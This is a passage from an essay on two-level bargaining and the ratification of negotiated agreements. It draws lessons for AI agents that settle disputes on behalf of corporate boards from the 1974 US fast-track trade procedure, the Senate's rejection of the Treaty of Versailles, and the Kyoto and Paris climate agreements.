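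The Trade Act of 1974 removed both problems for agreements on matters other than tariffs. Committees had 45 legislative days to consider a bill, and each chamber then had another 15 to vote on it, with no amendments and at most 20 hours of debate. In return, the president had to consult the relevant committees during the talks and give Congress 90 days' notice before signing. Ten members of Congress served as official advisers to the American delegation, up from five under the 1962 law. Putnam adds that committees of business and other private interests put likely objectors in contact with the negotiators, so they could see the trade-offs their demands involved.

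A ban on amendments preserves most of the negotiator's leverage, because Congress can still refuse a bad deal. But Congress can no longer add its own demands, as Senator DeConcini did with the Panama Canal treaty, so the other side can make its best offer without holding back concessions for a second round. The deadlines limit the delay, and consultation makes a refusal less likely.

Congress first used the procedure in 1979, when it approved the results of the next round of talks, including agreements on subjects other than tariffs. It later used the same procedure for the North American Free Trade Agreement. The voting rule doesn't fully explain the 1979 approval, since Congress was also better informed and the American negotiator, Robert Strauss, was good at winning its support. Congress also kept control of the procedure. It grants the procedure for limited periods and can withdraw it,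 as it threatened to do in 1991 if the administration ignored its instructions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fast-Track Legislative Procedures for Trade Agreements*. The grant made in 2015 ran until July 2021.

### A veto window

The House of Representatives had wanted something different in 1974. The House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees' *Summary of Senate Amendments to H.R. 10710, Trade Act of 1974* (1974) compares the two versions. Under the House bill, a trade agreement that required a change in American law would have taken effect unless either chamber vetoed it within 90 days. The Senate insisted that both chambers vote in favour, and its version became law. (In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against vetoes by a single chamber in an immigration case, so the House procedure would probably not have lasted.)

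A and B could give their boards 48 hours to object to a settlement, after which it would stand. Everyone would know when the wait ended, and a board could not block a deal by forgetting to vote. The settlement would also be reversible during those 48 hours, which would satisfy the concern behind the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. A veto window probably lowers both *f* and *s*, because a board has to act to refuse. It also weakens the argument from accountability, since a settlement can become binding even if no one has read it.

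Some experimental evidence favours letting the agent act without human approval. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played trading games in groups of three with help from an AI model. The model's proposals were better for the group than people's own, but players who received them as advice often changed or ignored them. Groups gained significantly more only when players could let the model act for them, yet 44 percent of players preferred the model as an adviser and 19 percent preferred it as a delegate. The researchers suggest delegation with a veto window but didn't test it. Players had fixed payoffs and nothing like a patent claim to protect, so the experiment is better evidence about whether people reject good deals than about whether they can catch bad ones.

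### Voting at the same time

If one side votes first, the other can use that approval to press for better terms. Panamanians approved the canal treaties in October 1977, and the US Senate attached its conditions the following spring. A and B can avoid this by having their boards send sealed votes to a neutral party, who announces only whether both approved.

If the two boards voted simultaneously, a board that voted no would not learn whether the other had voted yes, so it would gain less from refusing and asking for more. Simultaneous votes would also halve the wait if each board needs the same time to decide. They would not make either board more likely to approve, and two legislatures with different calendars would find them hard to arrange.

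### A truce during the review

A truce like the one suggested for the two payment networks reduces *c*, the cost of each day of review. In a lawsuit, A and B could ask the court to pause the case.

When waiting does little harm, a board can take longer to review an agreement and may spot more bad ones. A refusal also does less damage if the truce continues while the agents try again. But the truce shifts leverage to whichever side prefers the old terms, and that side may drag out its review. A fixed expiry date limits this, though it also gives the other side a deadline to exploit.

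### A fee for refusal

An offer is worth less if it may not be approved, and Putnam observes that the other side may exaggerate its doubts about approval to get better terms. The party making the offer can respond by promising to pay a fee if its board refuses, which costs it nothing if the board approves.

In the earlier example, A valued B's offer of 50 million dollars at only 48 million, because B's board might refuse and leave A with 30 million. If B promised to pay A 20 million if the board refused, A would get 50 million either way and would have no reason to ask for more.

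The fee would also change how B's board voted. Refusing already costs B 20 million, and the fee raises this to 40 million, the same amount that a refusal costs the two firms together. The board would therefore refuse the settlement only if it found a hidden problem that cost B more than 40 million. It would also stop refusing good settlements in the hope of a better offer.

But B would have to accept a settlement with a hidden cost of 30 million, which it would have refused without the fee. Its threats to refuse would also be less believable, so it would lose bargaining power. The board would need to approve the fee before talks began, because otherwise the agent would commit the firm to 20 million dollars without a vote. Between states, no court could easily collect the fee, although each state could deposit money with a third party. Many people would object to making a parliament pay for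 voting no, because it makes the vote less free.

### AI agents that obey treaties

A settlement can still fail after everyone has approved it if one side decides not to carry it out. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow instructions except where this would breach a designated treaty. Other states could then be more confident that the treaty would be kept. The article does not cover using AI to negotiate treaties, so humans could approve the text as usual and the agents would apply it.

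States could also ratify such a treaty before bargaining begins, to limit what their agents can agree to. Two governments might ratify a border agreement once and let their agents settle later disputes about patrols or crossings within its terms. Neither agent could sign away something the treaty protected, and routine disputes would not need a new vote. The states would have less flexibility, and the agents would have to interpret the treaty the same way. The article suggests that the agents apply the interpretation rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or that states set up special bodies to interpret the treaty.

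The proposal also works only if each state can check that the other's agents follow the treaty, and such checks could reveal military secrets. It covers only what the agents do. If two states agreed to withdraw from a border, an AI system managing one army's transport might refuse an order to stay, but the government could still order its soldiers to stay.

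## The Treaty of Versailles in the United States Senate

When President Woodrow Wilson negotiated peace with Germany in 1919, he had almost none of the safeguards that Congress later built into trade agreements. No vote had set limits in advance, the Senate could attach conditions to any treaty he negotiated, and no deadline forced it to decide. The Treaty of Versailles ended the First World War for the countries that ratified it. Its first part was the Covenant of the League of Nations, a new body meant to prevent wars. The Senate voted against the treaty in November 1919 and again in March 1920. According to Dearborn Public Schools (2017), the November vote was the first time the Senate had rejected a peace treaty.

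### A majority to change, two-thirds to approve

A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, so 33 of the Senate's 96 members in 1919 could block one if everyone voted. Amendments, *reservations* and most other questions need only a simple majority, according to GPO's *Treaties*, a chapter of the Senate's procedure manual. Reservations are conditions that change American obligations without necessarily changing the treaty's wording. Senators settle the amendments and reservations before they vote on approval.

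The two thresholds give a treaty's opponents a way to defeat it. Suppose 45 senators want a treaty as it stands, 36 want it with conditions and 15 want no treaty. The 36 and the 15 can attach conditions by 51 votes to 45. The 15 then vote against the result, and if 18 of the 45 dislike the conditions enough to join them, the treaty fails, although 81 of the 96 senators wanted it in some form. These numbers are invented, but the Senate of 1919 divided in much this way.

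### What Wilson won in Paris

Wilson, a Democrat, brought a draft of the Covenant home in February 1919 and discussed it over dinner with members of Congress. One guest was Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, who would soon lead the new Republican majority and chair the Foreign Relations Committee. Lodge objected above all to Article 10, under which League members would "respect and preserve" one another's territory and independence against external aggression. He thought it would commit American troops to other countries' wars.

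On 2 March, Lodge and two other senators met at his home to draft a declaration, as Constituting America's *Henry Cabot Lodge Senate Debate Of 1919 & The Treaty Of Versailles* recounts. It stated that the United States should not accept the league in the form then proposed. By 4 March, 37 Republican senators and senators-elect had signed it, four more than were needed to block ratification.

Wilson therefore returned to Paris with the kind of visible, hostile approver that should help a negotiator under the Schelling conjecture, and he won changes to the Covenant. He listed them for senators at the White House that August, in a meeting transcribed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919). The revised Covenant preserved the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy against European interference in the Americas. It kept the league out of members' domestic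 affairs and gave each member an explicit right to withdraw. Wilson also thought it clear that Congress would still decide whether to go to war.

Wilson told the senators that nobody in Paris had objected to spelling out what everyone already took for granted, but French delegates had opposed the Monroe Doctrine clause. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, had also withheld his support until the Americans gave assurances about their naval building programme. In the same weeks Wilson gave way on reparations, on a long occupation of the Rhineland and on Shantung, a Chinese province where Japan wanted the rights that Germany had held. Nobody can say how much he conceded to secure the senators' changes, because he had other reasons to yield, such as the risk that Japan would stay out of the league.

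The concession on Shantung then cost Wilson support at home. Several senators were unimpressed when he explained that wartime treaties had bound Britain and France to back Japan's claim, and that Japan had promised to return the province to China but would not name a date.

Driving a harder bargain with Germany would not have solved Wilson's problem in the Senate. Putnam notes that some of the treaty's American critics thought it punished the losing countries too severely, while others thought it was too lenient. Heavier reparations would have gained Wilson some votes and lost him others. In the lawsuit between A and B, A's board always prefers more money, but a settlement with many terms can divide a board just as the treaty divided the Senate.

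### The guarantee to France

France gave up major demands in return for an American promise that still needed the Senate's consent. Marshal Ferdinand Foch wanted the Rhine as Germany's western frontier, and Prime Minister Georges Clemenceau pressed for a Rhineland separate from Germany. In mid-March, about ten days after the senators' declaration, Lloyd George and Wilson offered to guarantee France against a German attack if it dropped these demands. Clemenceau accepted, over Foch's protests. France also got an Allied occupation of the Rhineland for up to fifteen years and a permanent ban on German troops there.

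The guarantee consisted of two further treaties, one British and one American, signed on 28 June 1919, the same day as the main treaty. Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, held formal "full powers" to negotiate the American one, and his memoir, *The Peace Negotiations* (1921), reproduces the document granting them. The British treaty was to take effect only when the American one did. Parliament approved the British treaty. Wilson sent the American treaty to the Senate on 29 July, but the Senate never voted on it, so France lost both guarantees.

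Clemenceau had partly prepared for this. Article 429 of the main treaty allowed the Allies to delay their withdrawal from the Rhineland if they considered the guarantees against German aggression insufficient. This clause and the occupation resemble the extra payment A would want from B to make up for the risk that B's board might refuse B's promise. They gave France little protection in the end. The last Allied troops left in June 1930, almost five years early, and German troops marched into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936.

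The main treaty took effect on 10 January 1920 without the United States, so France had given up its claim for good and had nothing from Washington in return. But the loss is easy to exaggerate. Wilson had told the senators that the United States would first have to be convinced that a German attack was unprovoked, and he had described the obligation as a moral one. Britain made a similar promise at Locarno in 1925 and still did not fight in 1936.

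### Reservations as amendments

Wilson delivered the treaty to the Senate himself on 10 July 1919. According to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and the League of Nations*, Lodge's committee held hearings from 31 July to 12 September, and the full Senate took up the treaty on 16 September. American Foreign Relations' *Congressional Power* describes how the hearings gave Republicans time to try to sway public opinion and showed how far Wilson had compromised in Paris.

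Lodge eventually proposed fourteen reservations, which *The Senate and the League of Nations* (Lodge, 1919) sets out in full. Four of them returned to subjects on which Wilson had already won changes. The United States alone would judge whether it had met its obligations before withdrawing from the league, which questions were domestic, and what the Monroe Doctrine meant. It would assume no obligation under Article 10, and would not use its forces under any part of the treaty, unless Congress decided to in the particular case. Under other reservations, it refused assent to the Shantung articles and rejected any league decision in which Britain and its dominions together had cast more than one vote.

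At the August meeting, Wilson had objected less to the content of such statements than to where the Senate would put them. He was willing for the United States to publish its interpretation of the treaty alongside its ratification. But he argued that if the interpretation were part of the ratification, every other government, including the German assembly at Weimar, would have to accept the Senate's language, and other countries would add their own reservations.

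Lodge thought that only an amendment to the text needed every party's agreement. He held that a reservation changed the treaty for the reserving country alone, and he understood that other governments accepted it by staying silent. Wilson replied that the authorities disagreed. The law later moved towards Lodge's view. Under article 20 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state usually accepts a reservation if it raises no objection within twelve months, though some treaties still require every party's acceptance.

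Senators treated amendments and reservations differently. On 27 October they voted 40 to 38 against amending the text to give the United States as many votes in the league as Britain and its dominions had together (Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 54*). They later passed Lodge's reservation on the same complaint.

Lodge's first version, however, required the allies to accept the reservations in writing rather than by silence. On 7 November the Senate voted 48 to 40 to make American ratification depend on such acceptance by three of the four main allies, Britain, France, Italy and Japan (Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 70*). This made the reservations a counter-offer, much as when B's board approves a settlement provided the figure is 45 million. In London, The Spectator called them "in effect serious amendments".

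The dispute over Article 10 was partly about whether it committed the United States to anything. Wilson called the article the backbone of the Covenant, yet told the senators that it created only a moral obligation and left Congress free to decide. Warren Harding, then a senator from Ohio, asked what use such an article was. Wilson answered that a moral obligation was superior to a legal one, though it left room for judgement. Lodge's reservation took away little if Wilson was right that Congress stayed free, but a great deal if other countries were counting on the moral obligation.

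### The tour and the votes

Wilson left Washington on 3 September to win over the public. Putnam interprets the tour as an attempt to interest more people in ratification, whereas most diplomats prefer secrecy. The tour failed. Wilson collapsed after a speech in Pueblo, Colorado, on 25 September and had a severe stroke a week later.

On 18 November Wilson wrote to Gilbert Hitchcock, who led the treaty's Democratic supporters, that Lodge's resolution meant "nullification of the treaty", and asked the supporters to vote against it. He expected this to lead to a vote he could accept. The next day the Senate rejected the treaty three times.

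| Date | Treaty put to the vote | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With Lodge's reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| 19 November 1919 | With Lodge's reservations, second vote | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| 19 March 1920 | With revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

The first and third results come from the Senate's own history, and the second comes from a newspaper report of the time in Utah Digital Newspapers. The second vote followed a motion to reconsider, which passed by 63 to 30 (Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 130*). Porter McCumber of North Dakota was the only Republican to vote for the treaty without reservations.

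In January 1920, five Democratic and four Republican senators spent two weeks looking for a compromise. The statements Lodge and Hitchcock gave afterwards, in *Reservations to the Treaty of Peace With Germany* (1920), show that the group made considerable progress. The senators provisionally agreed that the allies' silence would count as acceptance, which removed one of the harder conditions. They also accepted four reservations unchanged and reworded several others.

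The talks broke down over Article 10 and the Monroe Doctrine. The Democrats offered a milder reservation on Article 10 written by former president William Howard Taft, a Republican who supported the league. Lodge rejected it and, according to Hitchcock, would not propose anything else. On the Monroe Doctrine, the Democrats asked only to strike the words saying that the United States alone would interpret it. Lodge refused that too, because British delegates in Paris had said that the league would interpret it.

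The Senate then went through the reservations again. It voted 68 to 4 for one requiring Congress's approval before the country took charge of any former enemy territory (Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 198*), and 56 to 26 for the one on Article 10 (Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*). On 19 March it voted 49 to 35 for the treaty with these reservations, a majority but seven votes short of the two-thirds needed (the New York Times' *Senate Defeats Versailles Peace Treaty with a Vote of 49 to 35*, 1920).

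### The separate peace

The United States was still formally at war with Germany. Senator Philander Knox moved at once to end the state of war, but this did not happen until July 1921, through a resolution he had co-sponsored. By then Harding, who had questioned Wilson about Article 10, was president. On 25 August the two countries signed a separate treaty that gave the United States the rights and advantages it would have had under the Treaty of Versailles, while keeping it out of the league.

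The United States, whose Senate refused to ratify the treaty, got most of what it wanted two years late. The delay did some harm to Americans. Wilson told senators in August 1919 that copper mines were running at a loss and that zinc mines in three states were working at about half capacity, though he was pressing for a quick vote and had reason to make conditions sound bad. Most of the lasting harm fell on France and on the league, which lacked its main sponsor. Historians rank the rejection as the fifth-worst decision in American foreign policy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*. That ranking depends on how valuable American membership would have been, and under Lodge's reservations the United States would have joined the league without promising to defend anyone.

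### Why the treaty failed

The Senate would never have ratified the treaty as Wilson signed it. That version got 38 of 91 votes, and even the January compromise talks assumed some reservations. Versailles was thus partly a case of a negotiator misjudging his approver. Wilson had not consulted key Republican senators, including Lodge, according to the U.S. Senate, and this made a misjudgment more likely.

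But a treaty with reservations came close to passing. In the March vote, 21 Democrats and 28 Republicans supported it and 23 Democrats and 12 Republicans opposed it, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Ratification Defeated* (1920). If seven of those 23 Democrats had changed sides, the vote would have been 56 to 28, exactly two-thirds. If all of them had, it would have been 72 to 12. That fits Putnam's estimate that perhaps 80 percent of senators and of the public favoured the treaty with certain reservations. He also thinks Britain and France would have accepted the reservations.

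Putnam concludes that Wilson vetoed a treaty that both sides could have ratified, and quotes him telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." Wilson was an approver as well as the negotiator, so even 56 votes would not have settled the matter, because he would still have had to ratify the treaty. Senator Joseph Robinson, an Arkansas Democrat, had warned in November that Wilson would probably refuse even to seek the allies' agreement to the reservations.

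This explanation is convincing for the March vote but overstates Wilson's control over the Democrats. Robinson said that the reservation on Article 10 destroyed the league's most vital provision, and he might well have voted no even without a letter from the White House. A few Democrats, such as James Reed of Missouri, opposed the league outright, and no one could have won over 12 of the Republicans. William Borah of Idaho said that the reservations had not met his objections, which fits the strategy in the invented example, where opponents help to add conditions and then vote against the result.

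Lodge's motives are harder to judge. Putnam suggests that he may have been holding out for a better treaty that other countries would still accept, which could explain his conduct in 1919. But in January 1920 Lodge turned down a compromise and offered none of his own, which looks more like a fixed limit on the terms he would accept, or a willingness to let the treaty fail.

Wilson's stroke probably mattered less than accounts of his clouded judgement suggest. On 19 August, weeks before he fell ill, he had already rejected reservations in the ratification. His illness may have hardened that position and kept him from bargaining in person during the winter.

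On balance, Wilson's refusal to compromise was the main reason the treaty failed in March 1920, and Lodge's refusal was nearly as important. The requirement for Senate approval made that failure possible. It also gave senators four changes to the Covenant, but these did not persuade enough of them.

### What carries over to AI agents

France's loss applies most directly to settlements between AI systems. Suppose A's agent agrees to drop A's lawsuit in return for 50 million dollars from B, paid over three years, and a payment guarantee from B's parent company. If the guarantee is a separate document that needs a separate vote, A can end up without it after dropping the lawsuit. A's release of its claims should take effect only when the parent's board has approved the guarantee. France could have asked for something similar, such as a clause reopening the Rhineland question if the Senate did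 not approve the American treaty by a certain date. Article 429 was a cautious version of such a clause.

The two thresholds would cause the same trouble in a company. If a simple majority of shareholders can attach conditions to a settlement but approval takes two-thirds, a hostile minority can help add conditions until the settlement's supporters give up. Requiring the same majority for both votes would make that harder, and a ban on conditions, like the one in the 1974 trade law, would prevent it.

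An approver's early warning is useful only if it includes the terms the approver would accept. The declaration of March 1919 rejected the draft Covenant but proposed no acceptable wording, so Wilson reopened negotiations, made concessions to get four changes, and then faced reservations on the same four subjects. A's board would do better to give its agent the exact wording it wants on a release of claims. The board would also have to keep to that wording, which Lodge had never promised to do.

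Reservations work poorly for a settlement between two firms, which has only one set of terms, whereas dozens of states can each join a treaty on slightly different terms. Wilson's fear of long delays also applies less to AI negotiations, because AI agents could draft a revised text and check it with every party in minutes. The approvers would still have to vote again, though, and with many parties that could take as long as it did in 1919.

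Partisanship played a larger role in 1919 than it would in most companies. Wilson's Republican opponents wanted to win the 1920 presidential election, and some had reasons to deny him a success whatever the treaty contained. Settlements between states would still face that problem even if AI systems negotiated them. A takeover fight or a rivalry between directors can split a company's board, but directors usually benefit when the company does well.

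An AI agent won't have a stroke, as Wilson did, and it has no place in history to protect. It also need not have his power to block a revised agreement, because A could require it to relay every counter-offer, including ones that undo terms it had secured. The person who deployed the agent might still block a revision, however. A chief executive who had promised shareholders a settlement with no admission of fault might refuse to send back a version that admitted fault, even if most of the board would accept it.

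## The Kyoto Protocol and the United States

In 1919 senators told Woodrow Wilson what they disliked about his treaty but not what they would accept. In 1997 the Senate set written conditions for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, more than four months before the final talks. American negotiators then agreed to terms that did not meet those conditions, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

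That treaty was the Kyoto Protocol, a supplement to the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. The Senate had approved the convention, which set industrialised countries the non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The protocol would give each of them a binding limit.

### The Senate's two conditions

In 1995 the convention's members agreed in Berlin that the new limits would apply only to industrialised countries, including Russia and much of eastern Europe. American officials accepted this against the advice of several members of Congress, who feared that their constituents would pay for emission cuts while other large economies paid nothing. *Why the United States did not become a party* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010) describes senators' growing feeling that the administration was ignoring them.

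On 25 July 1997 the Senate passed a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat whom Carter had sent to Bonn in 1978, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. Under the US Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should not sign a protocol that set new limits for industrialised countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries over the same period. It also should not sign one that would seriously harm the American economy. The vote was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the US Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997).

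Anyone could check the condition on developing countries by reading the protocol. The economic condition was vaguer, so senators could decide later what counted as serious harm. The resolution was only advisory, so Clinton remained free to sign.

The condition on developing countries contradicted what governments had agreed in Berlin. McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, think that any feasible treaty would have broken both conditions. If they are right, the Senate's win-set did not overlap with everyone else's, and the American negotiators could have known this before they left for Japan. Senators warned them that autumn, and the Congressional Record includes a statement that there was "simply no way" for the terms then under discussion to satisfy the resolution. After Clinton announced his negotiating position, a senator complained, also in the Record, that it "falls woefully short".

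### A signature without a vote

At Kyoto in December 1997, the American delegation at first held out for a limit equal to U.S. emissions in 1990. Then Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to show more flexibility. The United States accepted a limit 7 percent below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 percent and Japan one of 6 percent, while Russia could return to its 1990 level. Developing countries accepted no limits.

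The Americans did win considerable flexibility in how countries could meet their limits. Countries could trade emission allowances with one another and earn credit by paying for cuts in developing countries. This made the 7 percent cut cheaper, which helped with the Senate's economic condition but not with its condition that developing countries also commit to limits.

In November 1998 Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced that his country would adopt a voluntary emissions limit. The United States signed the protocol within 24 hours, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate. A former American official told Hovi and colleagues that the administration would not submit it until important developing countries took on commitments, "because we knew it was going to be shredded".

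Approving the protocol would have taken 67 votes in a full Senate. Even if all five senators who missed the 1997 vote had favoured it, 62 of the other 95 would have had to change their minds or decide that new commitments from developing countries met their objection. Congress would also have had to pass laws to carry out the emissions cuts, which often takes 60 votes in the Senate.

President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. His objections repeated the Senate's two conditions almost word for word, and he cited the 95 to 0 vote.

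### Was it involuntary defection?

Kyoto is a poor example of involuntary defection. Such defection normally depends on negotiators being unsure what their approver wants, but the Senate had announced its objections in advance, and it never voted on the protocol. The nearest parallel is the agreement on the American Selling Price, whose negotiators also ignored a resolution from Congress, though that agreement did reach Congress.

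Bush's rejection was closer to a voluntary choice. He opposed the protocol himself, so a friendlier Senate would have made no difference while he was president. His rejection did not breach the protocol, because the United States had signed it subject to ratification.

It is harder to explain why the delegation agreed to the terms. Hovi and colleagues put three explanations to 26 people who had taken part in the climate talks or watched them closely. Nine were German, eight Norwegian and nine American.

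According to one explanation, other governments thought the Senate was bluffing. Some Europeans suspected the Americans of hiding behind the Senate, and one German recalled a general belief that a determined president could override it. Byrd gave some support to this reading in 2003, when he called his resolution "an effort to strengthen the hand of the administration". An American interviewee doubted that the White House and the Senate could have coordinated such a tactic, because they were barely on speaking terms. If the Europeans did discount the resolution, the case fits the Schelling conjecture poorly, because they took the Senate's limit for a bargaining tactic even though the Senate was as firm as an approver can be.

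Another explanation is that European governments preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. Interviewees gave this explanation the least support, with good reason. The Europeans had conceded emissions trading to get the Americans in, and most delegations thought a treaty without the United States would be worth little.

The best-supported explanation, and the most cynical, is that Clinton and Gore had given up on the Senate and signed to look concerned about the climate. Several interviewees said the administration had no plan for winning senators over. Others pointed out that Clinton kept looking for terms the Senate might accept, in talks with developing countries and at a conference in The Hague in November 2000, and that signing brought him no obvious political benefit.

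The ranking deserves only moderate trust. Most of the interviews took place in 2008, when the outcome was known, and the interviewers read the three explanations aloud, which may have steered the answers. Some of the Americans interviewed had worked for Clinton. The dates of the signature and of Menem's announcement suggest a less cynical explanation. The administration seems to have signed hoping to bring the terms within the Senate's limits afterwards, country by country, without much of a plan if that failed.

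Consultation would not have solved this. Congressional observers attended the talks and were in close contact with the delegation, so the negotiators had the advice but lacked the will to follow it. An AI agent held by ordinary code to the Senate's condition on developing countries would have left Kyoto without accepting the terms. It is unclear whether that would have been better, since the other countries might then have dropped emissions trading or given up on the treaty.

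### Fifty-five countries and 55 percent

The protocol would take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A threshold like this protects each country from making expensive cuts while most others make none. It also gives bargaining power to any country whose ratification is needed to meet it.

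The United States accounted for 36 percent of those emissions and Russia for 17.4 percent, according to Down To Earth's *Rescued or doomed*. After the United States withdrew, the remaining countries accounted for 64 percent, so the protocol could reach its 55 percent threshold only if those that refused to ratify accounted for no more than 9 percent. It therefore needed Russia, and either Japan or both Canada and Australia. A threshold of 65 percent would have given the United States a veto. The other countries could have met a threshold of 45 percent without Russia, since they accounted for 46.6 percent.

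The talks in The Hague had collapsed, mainly over how much credit countries should get for *sinks*, the forests and farmland that absorb carbon. When negotiators met again in Bonn in July 2001, the European Union gave way on sinks. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 July 2001* (2001) notes the irony that the compromise might have satisfied the Americans eight months earlier. The American exit also changed the argument over penalties for countries that missed their limits. The United States, the European Union, Canada and the developing countries had wanted legally binding penalties, and Japan, Russia and Australia had been in the minority. In Bonn, the protocol needed that minority's votes.

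The figures below are annual caps on forest credits, in millions of tons of carbon. A ton of carbon corresponds to about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide.

| Country | Credit for managed forests | Other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13 | No legally binding penalties for the time being |
| Canada | 12 | Credit for cropland and grazing land as well |
| Russia | 17.6, raised to 33 | A larger surplus of allowances to sell, and European support for joining the World Trade Organization |

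Japan's credit equalled about 4 percent of its base-year emissions, according to Rising Tide's *Summary of the Climate Change Agreement COP6.5 (BONN), 16th-23rd July 2001* (2001), so forests could cover about two-thirds of its 6 percent cut. The Canadian government reported estimates that sinks would deliver 25 to 30 percent of Canada's target. In *U.S. Left Out of Warming Treaty* (*The Washington Post*, 2001), Drozdiak called the result a victory for Japan, which had got most of what it wanted.

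Russia asked for more after ministers had settled the Bonn deal but before they adopted it. At the next conference, in Marrakesh, the members of the UNFCCC granted it the higher figure. Russian emissions had already fallen 28 percent during the 1990s, so Russia could meet its limit without cuts and have allowances left to sell. Drozdiak reported that these might bring in as much as 10 billion dollars a year. That was before the loss of the United States, the largest likely buyer, had affected the market. An early deal with Denmark in 2005 was worth 20 million euros.

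Even then, President Vladimir Putin did not ratify. According to McLean and Stone, he held out until the European Union dropped its objections to Russian membership of the World Trade Organization. Russia's lower house of parliament approved the protocol in October 2004 by 334 votes to 73, and it took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after Kyoto.

This bargaining weakened the emissions limits. McLean and Stone cite calculations that the average limit at Kyoto was 96.6 percent of 1990 emissions, and that the credits agreed by the end of 2001 raised it to 101 percent. On paper, the concessions that secured enough approvals eliminated the entire cut. Kyoto still created the first international rules for measuring and trading emissions, which the parties might not have had otherwise.

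Russia's leverage came from being indispensable, not from a tough approver at home, since Putin controlled his parliament. Any party to a settlement with many members could be in that position. Suppose B offers to settle with 100 claimants if the holders of 90 percent of the claims accept. A claimant with 12 percent can then block the settlement, and so can ask for extra. AI agents could work out within seconds which of their principals were indispensable, and all of those principals might hold out at once. B could promise every claimant the best terms that any claimant gets, which would make a private concession too expensive to grant.

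### What models and statistics predict

Game theorists have adapted Putnam's two stages to climate talks. In one model, two governments bargain over how much each will contribute to a shared benefit, such as a stable climate, and one of them also has to satisfy its voters. When voters must ratify the deal, as in the American system, contributions never exceed what the governments would contribute if neither had to satisfy voters. When the government instead faces an election, as in most of continental Europe, contributions can be higher.

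For example, suppose two governments would each agree to cut emissions by 5 percent if no one else had to approve the treaty. An approver who wants a cut of 10 percent still votes for 5, because 5 is better than nothing. An approver who would rather have no treaty than cut more than 3 percent forces the cut down to 3. A single yes-or-no vote can therefore lower the cut but not raise it. Voters who want 10 percent can do more in an election, because they can remove a government that agrees to only 5.

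The model leaves out approvers who, as in Humphreys's work, send a deal back for improvement, and it assumes that the government won't risk losing office over the treaty. Still, it matches what the Germans said about Kyoto. One told Hovi and colleagues that his delegation would have been "in big trouble" at home if the result had been much weaker.

McLean and Stone tested a different prediction, that countries where ratification looked difficult would get more generous emissions limits. They found no such effect, and no sign that more generous limits led countries to ratify sooner. Countries that had applied to join the European Union accepted much tighter limits than comparable countries, and they ratified quickly because membership required it. Poland's parliament, for example, had little choice, like a board that must approve a settlement or lose its main customer.

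McLean and Stone's evidence is weaker than their claim to have conclusively refuted the two-level explanation. Their test of whether the expected difficulty of ratification affected the limits covered 133 countries, most of which had no limit to bargain over. Japan and Canada plainly gained from being needed. The result is better read as a sign that what happened with the United States and Russia was unusual.

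### An agreement that needed no vote

Nigel Purvis, a former American climate negotiator, argued in *Paving the Way for U.S. Climate Leadership* (2008) that the United States should join climate agreements as executive agreements, which do not need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. He proposed this well before anyone tried it.

President Barack Obama's administration took a similar route with the Paris Agreement of 2015. Werksman explains that it expected a Republican Senate to reject a new climate treaty, so it sought a text the president could accept under existing authority. *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise*, a defence of the agreement in Lawfare, traces that authority to the president's constitutional powers, to laws such as the Clean Air Act, and to the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved.

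The emissions targets were the main difficulty, because a binding target would have strengthened the case for a Senate vote. In October 2015 the State Department assured Bob Corker, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking binding targets. That December, on the last afternoon of the talks, American officials noticed that Article 4.4 of the final text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. Secretary of State John Kerry insisted on "should", according to *the last minute correction to paris* (2015), and the change was made as a typographical correction.

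This time other governments understood that Congress could block a deal. France's foreign minister, who hosted the talks, had said that it would refuse any that came before it. Governments also accepted an approach they had rejected in 2009, under which each country chooses its own target and the others review its progress. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2019) attributes much of this turnaround to American influence and to the limits that American domestic politics placed on it. So the Senate shaped the agreement without voting on it, and every country's target became voluntary partly because Congress would not accept a binding one. Developing countries also made pledges, which brought Paris closer than Kyoto to what senators had demanded in 1997.

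Opponents thought the administration was wrong to bypass the Senate. The Heritage Foundation's *Obama’s Plan to Avoid Senate Review of the Paris Protocol* argues that doing so broke a commitment the executive branch had made in 1992, when it sought approval of the convention. Congress could not vote the agreement down, but the Heritage Foundation urged lawmakers not to fund its implementation.

### In, out, in and out again

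The United States joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016, and the agreement took effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after the talks ended. Like the Kyoto Protocol, it had a threshold of 55 countries and 55 percent of emissions, but this time the largest emitters joined quickly and no country had three years to bargain over whether it would join.

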